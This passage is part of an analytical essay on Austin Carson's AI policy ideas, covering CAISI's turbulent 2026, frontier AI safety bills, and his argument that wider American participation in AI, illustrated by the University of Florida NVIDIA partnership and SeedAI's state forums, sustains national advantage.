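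The bill contains several things Carson had wanted for years, above all the testbeds. Judging by the sponsors' summary, it has less of the public participation he once considered essential, because agencies, national laboratories and companies would run the testbeds. Some provisions follow recommendations from the existing AI advisory committee, according to the summary, which does not mention a broader committee like the one he proposed.

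### CAISI's difficult year

In 2026, CAISI had trouble continuing its work and telling people what it found, and a testing office must do both to be useful to outsiders.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that many considered CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. On May 1, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. It had earlier exposed serious security weaknesses in other DeepSeek models.

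But in April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department, which contains NIST, took down without explanation a description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that public findings help other researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that security agencies had a role, but asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". Earlier that month, the president had ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

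Some secrecy would fit Carson's proposals, since he wanted confidential channels for sensitive information. A general halt is much harder to reconcile with them, because auditors, colleges and local groups cannot learn from findings they never see.

CAISI's evaluations also seem to have had little influence on the government's most drastic decision about a model, Transformer found. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days before.

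The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

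Some federal testing continued. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Its regular budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

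The Future of AI Innovation Act would have helped with part of this. Transformer argued that writing CAISI into law would make it harder for an administration to push aside and might help it attract staff. But the sponsors' summary doesn't mention any protection for the director or duty to publish test results. Carson was right that the country needs a capable testing institution, but the events of 2026 show that writing CAISI into law might not have been enough to keep it independent.

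### The case for binding duties

Even an independent CAISI would have limited power over companies. As Transformer put it, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI firms is legally obliged to listen to it. Under a voluntary system, developers with problems to hide would have the least reason to cooperate.

Bullock gives an example of how a weak legal requirement can also fail. California requires frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Elon Musk's company xAI complied with a plan that describes its practices only cursorily. Bullock wants a federal agency that can set a minimum quality for such documents and make rules for auditors.

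Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a version of this in June 2026 in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would move CAISI out of NIST and authorize $100 million a year for it. Frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors, and CAISI would write rules on the auditors' conflicts of interest. In exchange, it would block for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

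Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He expected the preemption clause to block many laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, as well as stronger laws that states might otherwise pass by 2029. He also noticed that a company might be able to hire an auditor and then ignore its advice.

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to BillTrack50, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would leave states their powers over consumer protection and children's safety. ARI, Brad Carson's organization, said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill was better than the draft but still needed important changes. Austin Carson does not appear to have commented publicly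 on either proposal.

Binding duties would not have prevented all of CAISI's troubles. The Great American AI Act would rely on the same Commerce Department, and Bullock admits that the department might not treat the work as a priority. But duties on companies depend less on an active agency, because developers must still publish their own safety plans and a later administration can enforce the rule.

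Carson's institutions would still be needed under such a law, because auditors need reliable tests and regulators need staff who understand the results. Bullock argues that the government should start building this expertise now because it cannot do so in the middle of a crisis, which is close to Carson's advice about acting early. But testbeds and voluntary standards cannot make an unwilling company take part. In his 2023 statement, Carson referred to regulation and "rules of the road", so he plainly expected some rules, but he did not say which duties they should impose on developers.

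## What does he think would keep the United States ahead in AI?

Carson thinks the United States will stay ahead in AI if many more Americans can build with it. He puts more weight on how many people can apply AI to a problem they know well than on chips, data centers and the strongest models, the usual points of comparison in talk of a race with China. He thinks the country is leaving most of its talent unused.

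### From wider access to national strength

Carson begins his argument with the concentration of talent and equipment in a few companies. He told the Senate in 2023 that without intervention AI would "concentrate wealth and opportunity with a select few", as earlier technologies had.

Those few people can imagine only so many uses for AI. On Tech'ed Up in 2022, Carson said this was true of himself and everyone he had ever met at a tech company. He thought AI that could write code made the waste worse, because people with no programming training would soon be able to make useful software if somebody gave them the chance. In his Quorum talk that year, he gave the example of the oil company Shell and students at a community college, who were both working on predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when a machine will break. He wanted somebody to introduce them.

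He argued that if enough places do this, "local competitiveness" leads to national competitiveness. He thought America could have an "AI first-generation", modeled on China's "mobile first-generation", the people who came to the internet through their phones and became a new class of participants in the country's economy.

The comparison supports only part of his case. China's mobile boom shows how much a country can gain when huge numbers of people adopt a technology, but a few giant companies, such as Tencent and Alibaba, built the services most of them used. A technology can therefore spread widely without many people helping to build it. The example also makes it harder to treat broad adoption as an American specialty, since China achieved it.

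Carson treats AI as a competition. In Compass Datacenters' *Winning the AI Race Doesn't Mean Beating China*, a set of interviews, he says, "The brilliance of the American people is what will allow us to win." He also warns that AI will "unquestionably fail" when it ignores what people actually need, however powerful the system, though the condition about people's needs is the company's paraphrase. The title's claim about China is also the company's wording. Compass sells data center space, so it gains from growing demand for AI and from communities that believe AI will benefit them.

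By August 2025 Carson was describing concentration as dangerous as well as wasteful. Kauffman reported that Carson's "biggest fear" was that "an extraordinarily small number of people" in the Bay Area, Washington and New York would develop and regulate AI. "The fewer people we have involved, the more dangerous it is," he said. This argument is persuasive about who makes decisions, because a small group will miss harms that fall on other people, but less so about who has access to the most powerful systems, because each additional user might misuse them.

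In the same interview, Carson said Congress was stuck in a "waiting pattern". Kauffman connects this to the release of powerful Chinese open models, and paraphrases Carson as saying that the release made it more urgent to build American leadership. Carson said "the U.S. has got to be prepared".

In 2023 Carson wanted colleges and towns to build on open models because they are cheap and adaptable. He did not spell out how Chinese open models complicate his plans. If the best free model comes from China, a college in Ohio gets the access he wanted for it, but its students learn on a Chinese company's technology. Widening access can then conflict with keeping the United States ahead, unless American developers also release strong open models.

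### What happened in Florida

Carson's main evidence that AI can develop outside the usual centers is the University of Florida project he worked on at NVIDIA. He told the Quorum audience that the project had pushed aside "misconceptions about the inevitability" of where AI develops. He also said he had encountered "a strong negativity approaching nihilism" about whether a broader range of people could take part.

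The gift was smaller than Carson remembered. It was $50 million, and the university added $20 million, according to the University of Florida's *UF announces $70 million artificial intelligence partnership with NVIDIA* (2020). Chris Malachowsky, the NVIDIA co-founder who had studied there, gave half the gift, and NVIDIA gave the other half in hardware, software, training and services. The university promised to hire 100 more professors working on AI and to teach AI in every discipline. It expected to produce 30,000 "AI-enabled" graduates by 2030, according to Guru3D's *University of Florida, NVIDIA to Build Fastest AI Supercomputer in Academia*.

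In the announcement, Carson's former boss, Representative McCaul of Texas, praised the Florida project and said he looked forward to seeing AI supercomputing reach other research centers, such as one in Austin. Carson says such projects win support this way, when lawmakers have their own states in mind.

Five years later, much of the plan was in place. The University of Florida (2025) reported more than 100 new AI faculty, 230 courses in AI and data science, and nearly 7,000 users of its supercomputer, HiPerGator. Staff and students could also try more than 40 language models through a campus service. NVIDIA's *‘Starship for the Mind’* puts the number of new faculty at more than 110, in addition to 300 already working on AI, and credits extra state funding.

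These results support Carson's claim that a university far from Silicon Valley can build up AI quickly. They are weaker evidence that other places could copy it, because Florida already had 300 people in the field, a supercomputer it had run since 2013, and a graduate who had co-founded NVIDIA. Carson joked on Tech'ed Up about the people who heard of the gift and wanted a free giant computer too.

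The university says that more than 60 percent of its $1.33 billion research budget goes to projects that rely on HiPerGator. This is its most impressive figure, but HiPerGator is older than the gift, and some of those projects would have used it anyway. The university doesn't say how many of the 7,000 users come from the community colleges and minority-serving institutions that Carson cared about most.

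Some of Florida's gain may also be other states' loss, because a professor who moves from Georgia to Gainesville adds to Florida's capacity but not to the country's. The project would be evidence about national competitiveness only if it trained people who would not otherwise have entered the field or made researchers more productive.

NVIDIA benefited from the arrangement. In December 2024 the university's trustees approved $24 million for a new NVIDIA machine (University of Florida, 2024). The university later described it as a $33 million purchase, which is more than NVIDIA's original in-kind contribution. Carson estimated in 2022 that NVIDIA's platform powered 80 to 90 percent of all AI training. The Florida project brought computing to a new place but kept the same supplier, and Carson mostly doesn't address that kind of concentration in his argument.

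### Faster science

Since 2025 Carson has applied the same idea to scientific research. That March, Senators Heinrich and Rounds announced the American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. SeedAI is one of its many supporters, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

*American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, from the Office of Senator Heinrich, describes a project with five parts. The project would build the world's largest collection of scientific data and make it usable by AI, give researchers the largest supply of advanced computing, and develop AI assistants for routine laboratory work. It would also help experts in different fields collaborate, and speed up regulation so that vaccines and treatments could reach the market in weeks or months instead of years. The part on collaboration is closest to Carson's argument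 because it refers to "immense, untapped brilliance across our nation".

Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued for the project in RealClearPolicy's *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis* (2025). He wrote that American productivity growth had fallen from 3.2 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.8 percent, while China had taken the lead in batteries, hypersonics and some communications technology. He pointed out that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from public data such as the Protein Data Bank. That example supports Carson's argument because one company built AlphaFold but depended on data that a great many scientists had contributed to a shared resource.

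SeedAI leads a coalition called Accelerate Science Now, which works for the same ends. Its members include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and the Federation of American Scientists, according to OpenMined, a nonprofit that joined to work on sharing private data safely. The coalition's four aims include participation "across the country" and keeping the American lead in computing for science, so Carson's organization doesn't treat broad participation as a substitute for computing power. SeedAI's *Accelerate Science Now* (2025), the coalition's podcast, is about how to make science "move faster and work better for everyone".

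Carson's own reasoning about the tenfold goal is harder to determine. The Office of Senator Heinrich's *What Leaders Are Saying About the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)* collects 22 endorsements, including one from SeedAI board member Jack Clark, but none from Carson. In *AI for Science and Discovery, w/Austin Carson*, an episode of the Dynamist podcast, Carson and Swarztrauber (2025) discussed AI's effect on science and how it could benefit people outside coastal cities. The question in the episode's notes about whether the benefits will get past "elite coastal institutions" is the show's, not Carson's. Carson and his colleague Joshua New also discussed the opportunities and risks of AI in science on CSIS's *Advancing AI Readiness with SeedAI's Austin Carson and Joshua New*, but the published summary lists the topics without quoting either man.

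The goal needs a definition, because the sponsors don't say on their page what "ten times faster" would measure. Counting papers would reward researchers for splitting one finding across several, and the time from discovery to treatment depends heavily on trials and regulators. Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter from researchers there, welcomed the senators' interest in better metrics and in finding out what holds science back.

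The Trump administration has a more modest target. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* would connect supercomputers, laboratories and datasets to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That requires growth of about 7 percent a year, while a tenfold gain between early 2025 and the end of 2030 requires nearly 50 percent.

Even a large gain might not spread as Carson hopes. In *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project Request for Information*, Singh and Metcalf (2025) drew on their research in laboratories to argue that the acceleration is "neither neutral nor uniform" and creates new forms of dependence. A small college whose chemists rely on one company's model will do more chemistry, but it will have little say if the company changes the price or withdraws the model.

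### Taking the idea to the states

SeedAI applies Carson's argument through AI Across America, a series of local forums it began in 2022. SeedAI's *AI Across America* lists 2026 events in Atlanta, Baton Rouge, Birmingham, Nashville, Oxford and Salt Lake City, none of which is a usual center of the AI industry.

For example, SeedAI's partners for the Birmingham forum, scheduled for October 14, included the University of Alabama, an Auburn University center, a startup hub and the state's economic development partnership. The agenda began with how Alabama could turn research spending into economic benefit. Carson was to moderate the next panel, on how AI speeds up research, with professors from three Alabama universities. Later panels were to cover state and city rules for AI, who can use Alabama's computers, what communities get from new data centers, and how to keep AI companies in the state.

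These are practical questions that local people are well placed to answer. But the forum did more to widen participation geographically than to include a range of Alabamians, and its list of speakers was less broad than Carson's rhetoric. Most of them run a university research office, a state agency, a business group or something similar. The panel on what communities get from data centers included an Alabama Power executive and the head of a county chamber of commerce, but nobody listed as speaking for residents or workers.

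SeedAI's work has contributed to state planning in Arkansas. *AI-Ready America* (McDonald, Fowler and McGough, 2026) presented plans for a state AI hub under a program from the National Science Foundation and three other federal agencies. The hub would bring together schools, employers and government, collect training materials, and write a plan for the state. The presentation's map of trusted local networks draws on organizations that SeedAI had named in a workshop report. The program offers one award per state, worth $1 million a year for three years, which can pay for coordinators and courses but not for a computer like Florida's.

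### Does the biggest computer win?

Many people would say that Carson is working on the wrong problem, because a country leads in AI by concentrating chips, electricity and researchers in a few places. On this view, a hundred smaller centers would train weaker models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that training AI with more computing, power and data has consistently improved performance. Florida's upgraded machine has 504 of NVIDIA's advanced chips, while leading developers use many thousands at a time. A Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode states the position in its title, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*.

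The lead could also compound if the strongest models help researchers build the next ones. In that case, training at community colleges would not close the gap. Some advantages, such as finding security flaws before an adversary does, may go almost entirely to whoever has the best system.

Carson has a good reply if the contest is economic. A model adds little to the economy until businesses, hospitals and laboratories use it, and most of them are outside San Francisco. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a 2026 New York Times podcast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the competition is hard to call a race because the United States and China want different things from AI. The episode also covers China's advantages in energy and deployment, the limits on its chips, and America's need to put more AI to use.

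But that reply supports using AI widely more than building it widely. A company in California can sell the same model to a clinic in Birmingham and a factory in Tulsa. Carson has to show that people in those places would make something better, or make it sooner, if they also had their own computing, data and experts. He is probably right about problems that depend on local knowledge, but probably wrong if he means that breadth could make up for falling behind at the frontier. His coalition's aim on computing suggests that he doesn't mean this.

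In *Scaling Laws* in March 2026, Carson also discussed public computing, research funding, immigration and expertise in Congress as sources of national strength (Frazier, Watney and Carson, 2026). The host wrote in a summary that these "boring" subjects may matter more than headline-grabbing rules, but didn't specify which immigration or funding policies Carson favors.

Chip export controls are the most direct policy for keeping a lead in computing, and Carson's former employer makes the chips they restrict. He doesn't mention the controls in his 2022 podcast and Quorum talk, or in his 2023 Senate statement, which came about a year after Washington imposed broad limits on sales to China. No position of his on the subject has turned up. His argument could fit with supporting or opposing the controls, since someone who wants more Americans to have computing might also want China to have less,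 or might care much more about expanding American access than limiting China's.

### What would count as evidence

Carson's claim is testable, but SeedAI and Florida mostly publish counts of inputs and activity, such as courses, users and people reached. Better evidence would come from comparing places that received computing and training with similar places that did not, over several years. The comparison would cover whether local firms adopted AI sooner, whether new companies survived, and whether researchers produced results that others built on. It would also have to exclude people and companies that had moved from another state.

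The federal program behind the Arkansas plan will make its awards in three rounds, so researchers could compare states that win early with states that apply and have to wait. The comparison would be imperfect because the first winners may already be better organized, and $1 million a year may be too little to have a noticeable effect on a state's economy. Researchers would get a clearer answer by studying larger differences in access to computing, particularly if they also asked how much the same money would have achieved at a national laboratory or a leading AI company.
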